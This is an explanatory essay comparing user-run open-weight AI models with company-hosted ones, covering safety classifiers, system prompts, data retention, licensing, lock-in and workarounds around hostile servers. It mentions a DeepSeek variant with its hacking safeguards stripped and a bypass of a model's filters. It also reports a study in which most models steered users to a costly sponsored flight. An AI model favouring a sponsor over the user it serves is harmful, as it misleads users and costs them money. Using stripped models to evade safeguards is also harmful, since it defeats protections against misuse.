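# Who should control AI: models run by their users or models hosted by companies

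## What changes when a model runs on your own machine

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and services such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer their users. Most people who use a model have never had a copy of it. They type into a website or an app, which sends their words to a data centre, where a company's machines compute the reply. That company, the host, handles every request and can read what the user wrote, decline to answer, substitute another model, raise the price or close the service. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and a person with a suitable computer can run one of those without a host.

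People disagree about whether models should normally be run by their users or hosted by companies. Some want users to run models they control and to build ways around hosts that work against them, as early internet users did. Others argue that safeguards, monitoring and recall depend on having a host between the user and the model.

### Weights and inference

Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. During training, software reads batches of data, has the model predict an answer, measures the error and adjusts the weights, according to the tutorial *Understand open weights*. Technically's *Model weights*, a glossary entry for non-engineers, says that there are billions of these numbers and that anyone who copies them has copied the model.

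Inference means using the finished file. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and puts those through a long series of multiplications with the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token. *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "That movie was really", for which a model might give "amazing" a probability of 30%, "terrible" 28% and "disappointing" 3%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 rounds.

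A model's weights don't change as it runs, so a model that someone downloads in March is the same model in December unless its owner replaces it. A chatbot's "memory" of earlier conversations is therefore ordinary text that the app stores and feeds back into the model.

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Stanford HAI's *What is an Open-Weight Model?* defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, run, study and modify. Such a model usually isn't fully open source, because the developer withholds the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its standard definition of open source. Users can therefore change these models but can't fully check how they were made.

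### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published enough about its service to trace the request stage by stage. Other hosts arrange the stages differently, and some stages overlap in practice.

To use a hosted model such as Claude, a person first needs an account. For some uses, Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which an outside firm collects and holds. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ban an account if the user repeatedly breaks its rules, is under 18, or signed up from an unsupported location.

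The next step is the input filter, which consists of classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for something in a guarded area. On the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable line on general sale, classifiers run on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a passage in the lease could in principle set one off even though the tenant didn't write it. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic says it may make the filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its policies, and concedes that they sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content.

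The host then puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Every conversation in the Claude apps opens with one. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the wording of one version for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off; the company doesn't publish the others. Programmers who call the model from their own software, through an API, don't get this prompt. The service can also add instructions during a conversation to steer the reply if a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

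The model then runs, and classifiers check its output as well. When one fires on a Fable model, the service usually hands the request to a weaker model, shows a notice and labels the reply. It refuses some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The host chooses whether to show a notice. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's answers to certain requests about building advanced AI systems without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and within a day or so the company apologised and made the limits visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). People found out because Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document. Users would have had great trouble telling from the answers alone whether the model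 was restricted or simply bad at the task.

Last, the host keeps a record. If the tenant deletes the chat, Anthropic deletes it from storage within 30 days. If she has let the company train on her chats, it may keep them, without identifying details, for up to five years, and it keeps chats that its safety systems flag as violations for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI logs software developers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days by default. Customers can apply for an exemption, but OpenAI has to approve it and can withdraw it for particular models after written notice. Anthropic also uses such records in the account check, looking for patterns of violations across conversations, and may warn a user or close the account.

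### The same request at home

To do this locally, the tenant needs the weights, a tokenizer to split up the text, a runtime (the program that does the calculation; Ollama and llama.cpp are common ones) and enough memory to hold it all. *Open-weight AI models*, another tutorial, notes that a hosted service hides all these parts behind a single web request. On her own computer, the runtime loads the weights and calculates the answer without a network connection.

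When a user runs a model on her own machine, most of the stages of a hosted service are gone. There is no account, and no filter unless she installs one. She or her software sets the system prompt. If the program keeps a history, it is stored on her own disk.

A model running on your own machine keeps the training its developer gave it. If it learned to decline certain requests, it will go on declining them until somebody alters the weights, as some people do. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, points readers to a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its safeguards on hacking removed from the weights.

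A local model runs on the user's own machine, but data can still leave that machine. If the model looks up tenancy law on the web, the search company sees the query. Nobody can repair a local model remotely, either. When Anthropic learned of a way past Fable 5's filters, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Every user of the service got the change, whether or not they wanted it. A local copy gets neither the repair nor the restriction.

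### Four arrangements

There are two cases between running a model in the company's data centre and running it on the tenant's laptop, and much of the argument about control depends on them.

An open-weight model can also run on the servers of a company that didn't make it. Lee's example is Maple, which offers several such models for $20 a month. Maple runs them in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's operator. Lee concludes that Maple can't spy on conversations. That is right if the hardware works as designed and Maple has set it up properly, so users still have to trust someone, but they aren't relying only on a company's promise about what it does with their data.

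The other is an open-weight model on machines that an organisation rents. A hospital might download the weights and run them on servers in a cloud company's data centre. The model's developer never sees the staff's questions. But the hospital now hosts the model for its staff, so a nurse who uses it is in roughly the same position with the hospital as the tenant was with Anthropic.

| Who can... | Closed model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model on another company's servers | Open-weight model on machines an organisation rents | Open-weight model on the user's own device |
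|---|---|---|---|---|
| read the request | The developer | The host, unless sealed hardware shuts it out | The organisation; in principle also the owner of the machines | The user |
| refuse or alter the answer | The developer, through training, system prompt and filters | The host, through system prompt and filters; the developer, through training | The organisation; the developer, through training | The user; the developer, through training |
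| change or withdraw the model | The developer | The host, on its own service only | The organisation; the owner of the machines can end the rental | The user |
| set the price | The developer | The host, in competition with others that offer the same weights | The owner of the machines, for computing time | Nobody per request; the user pays for hardware and electricity |
| keep a copy of the request | The developer | The host, unless sealed hardware shuts it out | The organisation; in principle also the owner of the machines | The user |

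The table shows only what each party is able to do. Contracts, privacy law and the fear of losing customers all restrain hosts, and a company that can read a lease may never look at it. Companies also sell closed models through approved partners, as Anthropic does with Claude on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This arrangement adds a company to the first column without removing any.

The biggest change in the table is arguably from the first column to the second, even though the model still runs on somebody else's computer. A customer who has a dispute with the host of an open-weight model can look for another host that runs the same model, while a customer in a dispute with the developer of a closed model has to switch to a different one.

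In December 2026, the strongest models are closed and run on company servers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead and the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the year starting in January.

### What "decentralised" can mean

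Advocates of local models often call them decentralised, which can mean several things. It can refer to where models run, whether in a few data centres or on millions of devices. It can also refer to how many parties make models, since a million laptops running one developer's models all depend on that developer for the next version. Or it can refer to who sets the rules of use. For a downloaded model, those rules are in the licence, which determines who can access, use and share the model, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

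People who can run a model on their own machines may still lack the right to use it as they like. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMa model and the code to run them, so anybody could run it on their own hardware. But Meta also wrote the terms of use, and the Open Source Initiative objected that they prohibited commercial reuse, as Young (2026) recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*. A small business could have run LLaMa on its own computer, with no company filtering or logging its use, and still have had no right to use it for its trade.

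A licence gives a company less control over a model than hosting it does. Meta could not have switched off the copy on the user's own machine. It could only have sued, and only if it had found out about the breach. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters more to a company with a reputation and assets than to a private person.

### Hostile servers

A hostile server is a hosted service that acts against the interests of its user. The term applies to a particular request, not to a company as a whole. The same host can give the tenant honest advice about her deposit and then steer her towards an overpriced flight because someone else is paying it to do so.

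*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on recommending flights. The system prompt suggested favouring certain sponsoring airlines but did not require it, so a model could put the user first without disobeying. Each user had a choice of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well-off, compared with 49% for users who seemed poorer.

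The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so the experiment is no evidence that any real host does this, but it does show that a host could do it with a sentence or two that the user never sees. The problem starts with whoever writes the prompt. Several of the tested models, including DeepSeek and Llama, have open weights, and no airline would be paying for a line in the system prompt of a model on the tenant's own laptop. Hosts do have a reason to hold back. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper on advertising and subscriptions in AI services, points out that users who suspect commercial influence may trust the answers less.

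Suppose the tenant allowed Anthropic to train on her chats, then changed her mind and deleted the conversation about her lease. Anthropic will leave it out of future training, but the text stays in training runs already under way and in models it has already trained. Nobody has cheated her, and "hostile" is a strong word for this, but she wants the record gone, while the company holds the data and wants to use it to improve its product.

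The definition of a hostile server also covers cases where most people would side with the host, such as a service that refuses to help write malware. The refusal goes against the interests of the person who asked, so the server counts as hostile, but that does not establish that the host did anything wrong.

In *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, places the loss of control much earlier. He accepts that some services, such as those for communication, need somebody else's server. But when a server does computing that users could do with their own copy of a program, he holds that they have lost control of it, however the host behaves. On that view, the tenant gave up control of her computing when she sent her lease to the server, even if the answer she got back was honest.

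## The case for AI that its users control

People who want users to control their own AI argue from personal control, political freedom, cost and resilience. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Some require a model that runs on a machine the user controls, while others require only open weights and a choice of hosts.

### Control over your own computing

Stallman was already objecting to servers that do their users' computing for them before ChatGPT existed. He calls the practice "service as a software substitute". In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, he proposes that a job is your own computing if you could do it without contacting anyone else's computer, supposing you had free programs for every part of it, all the data, and powerful enough computers. ("Free" here means that users may run, study, change and share the program, whatever its price.) Translating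 a text passes this test. Buying something from a shop fails because the shop has to take part, and searching the web fails because the search company supplies the collection of pages.

Stallman argues that people deserve control over their own computing, which requires being able to change the program that does it. On somebody else's server, only the operator can change the program, so anyone who uses such a service gives up that control. He concludes that nobody should use one. Publishing the server's software doesn't solve the problem, because it frees the operator to change the program but still doesn't let users change the copy running on the server.

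Stallman applied this to language models in 2023, after Andrew Hyatt proposed a package called llm that connects them to Emacs, a text editor Stallman created. Asked whether a model's weights were "just data" or more like program code, Stallman (2023) replied that the answer wasn't crucial. He argued that weights help control how the system behaves, so developers should release them under a free licence. He also held that all hosted models are services that substitute for software, and that such services are always unjust.

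Ihor Radchenko (2023), an Emacs contributor, objected in the thread *New package: llm* that some models needed 64 gigabytes of memory or more, which many people's computers didn't have. He suggested that the thought experiment's assumption of computers of any capacity may no longer hold for most users. For them, a hosted model would be an ordinary service, as long as its licence was free and people who bought the hardware could run the same model at home.

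This objection misreads the test. Stallman asks people to imagine having the hardware to find out whose computing it is, and he writes in the same essay that lacking the computer makes no difference. The objection works better as a moral one, because a host that offers a large model to somebody with an old laptop takes away nothing she could otherwise have had. In his reply, Stallman (2023) granted that there may be no practical way to run a certain model except on a server. He called that unfortunate but denied that it made the service any less unjust. He wouldn't try to stop people from using it, but he wanted them to hear about the injustice before they decided.

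Radchenko answered that a user without the hardware could rent a remote server and run the model there. Stallman's essay already treats a rented machine as the user's own if the user decides what software it runs, though data is less secure there than at home. But the user also has to be able to move the model elsewhere. Hyatt mentioned that customers could pay OpenAI to train a customised version of its model. In a side thread, *Is ChatGTP SaaSS?*, Stallman (2023) compared that to writing a set of changes to a program without being able to get the program itself. The customer gains no control, because she can't run the result anywhere else.

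Radchenko also suggested that using ChatGPT might be a little like editing Wikipedia, a joint project rather than one's own computing, because OpenAI trains on its users' conversations. Stallman thought the differences were crucial. Wikipedia's editors choose to contribute, and they work on something free, whereas ChatGPT's users contribute without choosing to and get no rights in the result. Hosts that let users decide whether to share their chats for training have weakened his point about choice but not his point about rights.

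Stallman's argument therefore supports running models locally or on rented machines whose software the user chooses. It doesn't support merely choosing between hosts, because a subscriber to Maple, a service that runs open-weight models in sealed hardware, still can't change the model. Open weights aren't enough either, since the licence has to permit every use, and the licence for Meta's LLaMa did not. In a talk at FOSDEM, a developers' conference, the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, argued that training data should also be free, so that users could retrain a model from scratch. In 2026 Stallman told an interviewer that he had heard of one language model that seemed to come with this freedom, including the training inputs (Hall, in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*).

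The premise most open to doubt is that people deserve this control whatever the host does with its power. People hand their tax returns to accountants and their leases to lawyers, and few feel wronged, because professional duties and the freedom to go elsewhere protect them. Stallman would answer that a contract with a host protects only people who can detect a breach and afford to sue. That is a fair point about the abuse of power, but its force depends on how hosts behave. The principle was also easier to follow when it concerned text editors, which run on almost any computer. With large language models, following it can mean spending thousands of dollars on hardware or giving up the better model.

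### Political freedom

A hosting company can hand over the data it holds, and Stallman warns in the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that the state will force it to. This risk is central to *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy by Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents.

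Gladstein imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who needs AI to finish planning the next day's protest before dawn. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plan, a government can ask the company for it, and a spy or rogue employee can steal it. Gladstein cites OpenAI's transparency reports as evidence that big AI companies comply with government requests, and says they do so to stay in business in some countries. If she runs a model on her own laptop instead, no company has her plan.

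Gladstein argues that activists can't do without AI because their opponents already use it for surveillance and censorship, and people with typewriters can't fight a computerised state. He adds that closed models generally require a card from a trustworthy bank, which shuts out billions of people, while nobody can stop a person from downloading an open one. He concludes that open weights are the only way for dissidents, journalists and election monitors to use AI without leaking what they know.

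The word "only" is too strong. If sealed hardware of the kind Maple uses works as designed, the host can't hand over a readable copy of the plan, whereas police who seize a laptop may find the plan on its disk. The need for a bank card matters less than Gladstein suggests, because ChatGPT has a free version, though a dissident may well be reluctant to show the government ID that Anthropic asks some users for. A state that filters the internet can also block a site that offers models for download, even if it can't stop people from sharing copies on memory sticks.

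Gladstein concedes that local AI is still at an early stage and that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as building a website or compiling a report. HRF trains activists to use agents. In an earlier Journal of Democracy essay, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, Gladstein dates HRF's enthusiasm for them to January 2026, when an open-source agent program called OpenClaw became popular. OpenClaw works with any model, and users can store its accumulated memory and move it. But when it uses Claude, the requests still go to a company's servers, so an activist with only a phone can't have an agent that is both strong and private.

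Laptops and desktops can run better models than phones. In its newsletter, HRF reported in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had brought frontier-level AI closer to personal devices. In another issue, HRF asked what people risk by relying on a model from a company in an authoritarian country, which is an awkward question for an organisation that helps dissidents.

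Gladstein's argument comes closest to requiring a model on the user's own device. A choice of hosts does little for the dissident if her government can make the same demand of all of them. His argument and Stallman's also differ on the middle cases. Stallman accepts a rented server but rejects a sealed service. The sealed service may be better for the dissident, because she cares who can read the plan, and the owner of a rented server could in principle read it.

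In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) worries about who AI will empower. He borrows a distinction from George Orwell, who thought that tanks favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets and rifles favour democracy. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to Stanley like a tank. By August 2025 he saw some hope that AI would be more like a musket, because more companies could build models and useful ones had become small enough to run locally.

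In Stanley's worst case, one or a handful of organisations control the models that everyone uses. They could watch everybody and slant what people learn in ways too subtle to measure. They could also turn customers away, as card companies have blocked payments by sexually oriented businesses and by journalists whom officials disliked. He thinks this power would be enormous even if AI stopped improving.

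Stanley expects good local models to end gatekeeping, censorship and invasions of privacy by the big AI companies. That seems right for privacy but is less clear for slant, because a downloaded model keeps whatever biases its developer trained into it. People who fear a subtle bias need many developers to choose from, and running a model on a laptop doesn't give them that choice. Stanley partly allows for this, since he also says to watch training costs and the health of open-source research. His argument as a whole supports open weights from many developers, and the part about surveillance supports running models locally.

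### Lock-in and what it costs

The economic argument has the richest backers. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The chipmaker and 24 other companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla, signed it on 24 July 2026. More than 150 companies eventually signed, according to Gladstein.

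The signatories argue that open weights save money because an organisation can keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use small, specialised ones for everything else. They also expect competition to push prices down when many companies can run and adapt the same models. They say customers want to be sure they won't be locked into a single provider or lose the knowledge they build up.

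A customer can become locked in to a closed model just by making good use of it, even if the supplier does nothing wrong. Suppose a law firm with thirty staff starts using one. At first it could switch to another model in an afternoon. Over the following months, the service stores the staff's conversations and builds up a picture of how each person works. A new supplier would have neither. The firm also writes instructions, templates and small programs, and adjusts them until they work well with this model. Another model would respond differently, so somebody would have to rewrite and retest them all. The staff learn which questions the model handles well and when to distrust it, and they would have to learn that again with a new one.

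A little algebra gives the size of the problem. Let S be the one-off cost of switching, T the number of years over which the firm expects to recover it, q the yearly price of an equally good rival, and p the price it pays now. The firm gains by leaving only if

(p − q) × T > S,

so the host can charge up to q + S/T and still keep the customer. If switching would cost $60,000 and the firm looks three years ahead, the host can charge $20,000 a year more than its rival. That excess is rent extraction. As the firm stores more history and builds more tools, S rises, and so does the possible overcharge. The host can get there gradually, too. Stallman described services that gouge dependent users with repeated small price rises, none of which need be worth the trouble of leaving.

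However, a host that expects to overcharge customers later has a reason to offer them a discount at the start, which offsets some of the overcharge. AI may also lower S, since a capable model can do much of the rewriting and testing of the firm's tools. The algebra gives only an upper limit, and evidence is needed to show whether hosts have charged anything near it.

Open weights make it easier for a firm to switch hosts because it can keep the same model. Its tools still work, its staff can keep their habits, and it can take a customised version with it. But a host of open-weight models can hold on to customers' conversations just as a closed one can, so the firm has to keep its own copy or insist on a way to export them. The firm doesn't have to run the model on its own hardware to get these benefits, and buying hardware can also lock it in if next year's models need more memory. The economic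 argument therefore supports open weights and a choice of hosts, but supports local models only where they are cheaper.

The case for user-controlled AI also depends on open models being good enough. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. That will satisfy many customers, but those who need the best model still have no open alternative. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to holding open models back because a lasting gap would leave businesses reliant on a handful of firms.

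The strongest form of the worry about funding new models, which Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* credits to Jon Stokes, is that open weights may reduce the profit on paid inference until some labs can't pay for their next big training run. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, replies that a company can earn money elsewhere, for example from infrastructure or applications, and that others may still fund the work if one lab's business model fails. Several of the letter's signatories are well placed to earn money this way, since Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers and Microsoft rents them out. They therefore have a financial interest in many organisations running their own models, though this doesn't make them wrong about lock-in.

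### A model that belongs to one person

Closed services personalise their answers by tracking and summarising what each user has done, and the company keeps the record. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel would rather the record became part of something the user owned. He starts from the fear that when a company replaces a worker with an AI service, the worker's wages go to the AI provider. He concedes that local models alone wouldn't prevent this, since an employer could still automate the work.

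So he proposes a small model for each person, which its owner would train further on their own writing and preferences. A "Colin model" would reproduce his voice and reflect his tastes. Anyone who wanted its help would have to work with him, and he hopes this would make each person more valuable instead of replacing them. The plan would also require a way to stop people from stealing the models.

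Employers may be a bigger problem than theft. An employer already holds years of its staff's emails and documents, and could use them to train an imitation of a worker without asking for the worker's own model. It could also make access to that model a condition of the job. Raffel's plan would need labour law or contracts to support it, but he doesn't propose any. He does acknowledge that local models are still hard for ordinary people to choose and set up, that open weights are easier to misuse, and that the companies now giving away expensive models may stop. He would like more public funding for open models.

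Raffel's proposal needs weights that the owner can modify and keep, so a personalised account with a host isn't enough. A rented server could hold the model, but Raffel wants small models that run on the owner's machine. His case for local models is about property as much as privacy.

### Single points of failure

The July letter's signatories think that a few closed models are becoming single points of failure, meaning parts whose breakdown stops everything that relies on them. Intruders can break into closed models, people can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If thousands of hospitals, banks and public offices use the same model, a problem with it affects them all at once. If many organisations can run the models, a failure at one company does less damage.

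Customers can reduce downtime by using two hosts for the same open model. A host that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If two hosts fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. A customer could also keep accounts with two closed suppliers, but its tools might misbehave on the second model, whereas the second copy of an open model is identical. Hosts that rent space in the same data centre do not fail independently, because an outage there takes both down.

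A second host doesn't help when the fault is in the model, because every copy has it. The signatories argue that openness helps here because many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. They add that people defending computer systems need models comparable to those attackers have. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

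The comparison with software is loose because nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, so researchers depend mostly on testing. Fixes also reach people more slowly, since the owner of a local copy has to hear about them and install them. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

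Open weights on several hosts give most of the protection against outages and closures, but some users need more. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph cassava leaves and diagnose the plants with a small model that runs on their phones without a connection. A hosted model would be unavailable to them whenever the network is down. People who rely on old models may also need their own copies. Raffel complains that providers often retire versions that people rely on. Even an open-weight model can lose all its hosts if too few customers want it, but anyone who saved the weights can still use it.

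## The argument for building ways around hostile servers

People who run their own models still depend on other people's servers. They have to buy train tickets on the rail company's website, for example, and will probably go back to a hosted model when they need a stronger one. For these cases, some advocates of user control argue that people can write software that serves the user whatever the host wants, so users needn't wait for hosts to behave better or for lawmakers to make them.

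The best-known advocate of building ways around hostile servers is Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist who has worked for more than twenty years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF calls the approach "adversarial interoperability", which means making a new product work with an existing one without permission from the existing product's maker. Doctorow's usual example is printer ink. HP's printers check whether a cartridge came from HP, and rival firms worked out how to make their cartridges pass the check. Customers buy these cartridges knowingly, to avoid HP's prices.

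Doctorow thinks that workarounds also protect people who never use them. In an EFF interview, he imagines a company that could earn 2% more per user by making its advertisements 20% more intrusive. Somebody at the meeting points out that 20% of users might respond by installing an ad blocker, and the company would never earn anything from them again. It would be left with 80% × 1.02, or about 82%, of its old revenue. More generally, if a change raises revenue per remaining user by a fraction g and drives away a fraction f of users, it pays only when

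(1 − f)(1 + g) > 1.

If a change earns the company 2% more per user, it stops being profitable once about 2% of users leave, so a fairly small group of irritated people can protect everyone else. If it earns 30% more per user, the company can lose 23% of its users before the change loses money. Workarounds that only experts can use will therefore deter petty abuses better than lucrative ones.

### Software that takes the user's side

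A client is the program a person uses to access a server, such as a web browser or the ChatGPT app. *The loyal client* (Lane and Zuckerman, 2026) defines a client as loyal if it sides with the user when the user's interests conflict with the server's. The paper proposes four principles for judging loyalty and illustrates them by comparing browsers and email programs with Facebook.

A loyal client is protective: it guards the user's interests against others', as browsers do when they block pop-up windows. It is customisable, so the user controls what she sees and how. Facebook, by contrast, puts advertisements in her feed that she can't remove. It is interoperable, so she can choose a provider and change it later. Most email programs, for example, handle accounts from several companies and can send messages to any address. It is also usable, so it helps her do what she came to do instead of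 frustrating her with manipulative design. Lane and Zuckerman treat loyalty as a matter of degree.

Such a client needs a server that accepts its requests. The safest option is an open protocol, a public set of rules for exchanging data that no single company owns. Relying on one company's API is riskier. Reddit once had many independent apps, including one that worked with screen readers for blind people. When Reddit sharply raised the price of its API, some developers could no longer afford access and stopped maintaining their apps.

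Adversarial interoperability, or connecting to a service without its operator's permission, doesn't guarantee that software will be loyal to its user. In 1999, Microsoft forced its way into a rival's network mainly for its own benefit. Loyal software also doesn't have to be adversarial, since an email program can serve its user with every provider's permission.

### Four early workarounds

Usenet was a worldwide collection of discussion groups that predated the web. Computers at companies and universities exchanged messages by phone, and much of the traffic went through a few large machines whose owners could afford the phone bills. The administrators of those machines half-jokingly called themselves the backbone cabal. Users voted on proposals for new groups, but if the cabal refused to carry a group that had won its vote, it never reached most of the network. The cabal feared that a scandal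 would draw their employers' attention to Usenet, and they blocked groups on recreational drugs. They also blocked, for no obvious reason, a cooking group that wanted to be listed under recreation.

In 1987 John Gilmore, Gordon Moffett and Brian Reid created a separate branch of Usenet called alt., starting with the group alt.gourmand. Gilmore offered to pay for his computer to phone distant systems and deliver the alt. groups. A local administrator could take the ordinary groups from the backbone and the alt. groups from Gilmore, and the software showed readers a single Usenet. The cabal couldn't stop traffic that didn't cross its machines. According to EFF's essay on the alt. hierarchy, alt. became the most popular part of Usenet, and the scandal never came. But Lane and Zuckerman point out that nobody could reliably remove abusive posts, so users had to write their own filters, and Usenet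 eventually declined as spam flooded it and friendlier services appeared.

A committee of more than 20 department heads and computing specialists controlled the University of Minnesota's plans for a campus information system. By early 1991 it had spent months planning and had produced no code. It wanted the system to use the university's mainframe. Mark McCahill, Farhad Anklesaria and four other programmers then wrote Gopher in about three weeks. Gopher presented information as menus, and anyone with a personal computer could run a server. The committee forbade the team to continue. That April the team put the software online for anyone to take, and within months users elsewhere were calling the university's president to ask for a new version. The university lifted the ban, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016).

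At its peak Gopher had 6,958 servers, according to Minnesota Computing History's *Gopher Protocol*. But in 1993 the university announced a licence fee for commercial users, which felt like a betrayal to people who had contributed code. Faster modems also helped the web, which had pictures. Doctorow (2020), in *Gopher*, says that web browsers added support for Gopher addresses, so people could move to the web without losing anything stored on Gopher. He presents the story as adversarial interoperability. MinnPost's account reads more like a quarrel over who could write the campus system and on which machines. In both accounts, Gopher's users got around one controller but came under another, which could charge them.

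In the summer of 1999, AOL's two messaging services, AIM and ICQ, had 80 million users between them, and people had to use AIM to message their friends there. Microsoft's programmers worked out AIM's private protocol, so when MSN Messenger launched on 22 July, its users could also chat with their AIM contacts, according to Neowin's *Former Microsoft programmer looks back at AOL-MSN chat client wars*. At one stage AOL was breaking the connection by morning and Microsoft was repairing it by evening, according to Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014). According to a post that August to the security mailing list Bugtraq (1999), AOL changed its servers 13 times in a few weeks.

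AOL finally shut Microsoft out by exploiting a security flaw in its own program, AIM, on its customers' computers. Its servers used the flaw to check whether they were talking to a genuine copy of AIM, and Microsoft couldn't find a way around the check. Yet AOL had earlier shared details of the protocol to help Linux developers connect, as Tedium (2023) notes, and Yahoo and Prodigy used code that AOL had published. A project called Jabber, launched the same year, offered an open protocol with gateways to the other networks, and the companies gradually came to tolerate the gateways. Lane and Zuckerman count this as a victory for openness, though they concede that most people now chat on WhatsApp, Slack and Discord, which lack that openness.

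Ad blockers have done better. A website's owner controls what the server sends, but the user's browser assembles the page, and an extension can leave out the advertisements. Some sites try to get around blockers or rewrite their code to break extensions, but courts have upheld people's right to use blockers, and even Google, which sells advertising, lets people install them in Chrome. Doctorow says that more than half of web users now have an ad blocker. Blocking ads is harder on phones, because most companies push users towards their own apps, which don't accept extensions.

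The results depended heavily on how much each workaround needed from its opponent. The alt. groups didn't need the cabal's machines, and an ad blocker acts after the page has arrived. Messenger needed AOL's servers to accept every message.

### The same moves with AI

Hosts of AI models accept requests in slightly different formats, so a program written for one may not work with another. A common interface, such as any-llm from Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, translates between these formats. A customer can then send requests to another host, or to an open-weight model on their own machine, by changing one line in a settings file. John Dickerson, who runs Mozilla.ai, recommends keeping such a fallback because hosts can turn off access and, he says in *Sovereign AI* (2026), they do. In *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, Dash (2026) wants every large provider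 to know that its customers can replace it at any time, and judged in June that the tools for switching were already in good shape.

This isn't adversarial, since the customer pays for official access. But the interface doesn't make the models behave alike, so customers still have to retest their instructions. Dickerson suggests comparing a new model with the current one before switching, which a common interface makes much easier.

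Users can also keep the memory, files and tools that a model uses on their own computers. The program that supplies these to the model is often called a harness. Running the harness locally makes it easier to switch models, because the memory, files and tools stay with the user. Microsoft Word users gained a similar freedom when rivals reverse-engineered its private document format, which let people open their old files in other programs. However, requests to a hosted model still go to the host even with a local harness, as they do when OpenClaw uses Claude.

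A bolder move is to connect to a hosted model with an unofficial program. A subscriber might want one that hides advertisements, keeps her own record of conversations or works better with a screen reader. If the host provides no suitable API, the program has to imitate the official app, which puts its developer in Microsoft's position in 1999. Every request passes through the host's servers, so the host can keep changing the format or close the account. It may have a decent reason, because a flat monthly price makes sense for what one person can type, and an automated program could use many times as much computing. If the host does provide an API, it can still raise the price, as Reddit did. This seems the least likely of these moves to last.

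An agent that deals with websites for its user is closer to an ad blocker. It can read the page as it appears in her browser, ignore the sponsored results and compare prices. But a shop can refuse the agent's order, so it has more power over an agent than over an ad blocker.

The AI counterpart of Gilmore's phone bill is a server shared by a group of users, who could buy or rent machines, run an open-weight model on them and set their own rules. Dickerson points to SETI@home and Folding@home, projects in which volunteers lent their computers for scientific calculations. He also cites the company Covenant, which trained a 72-billion-weight model in a fully decentralised way in March 2026. It wasn't among the best models, but few people had thought the method could work at that scale. A cooperative would still be a host, and its members would have to trust whoever administered the server, but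 unlike ChatGPT's customers, they could vote that person out.

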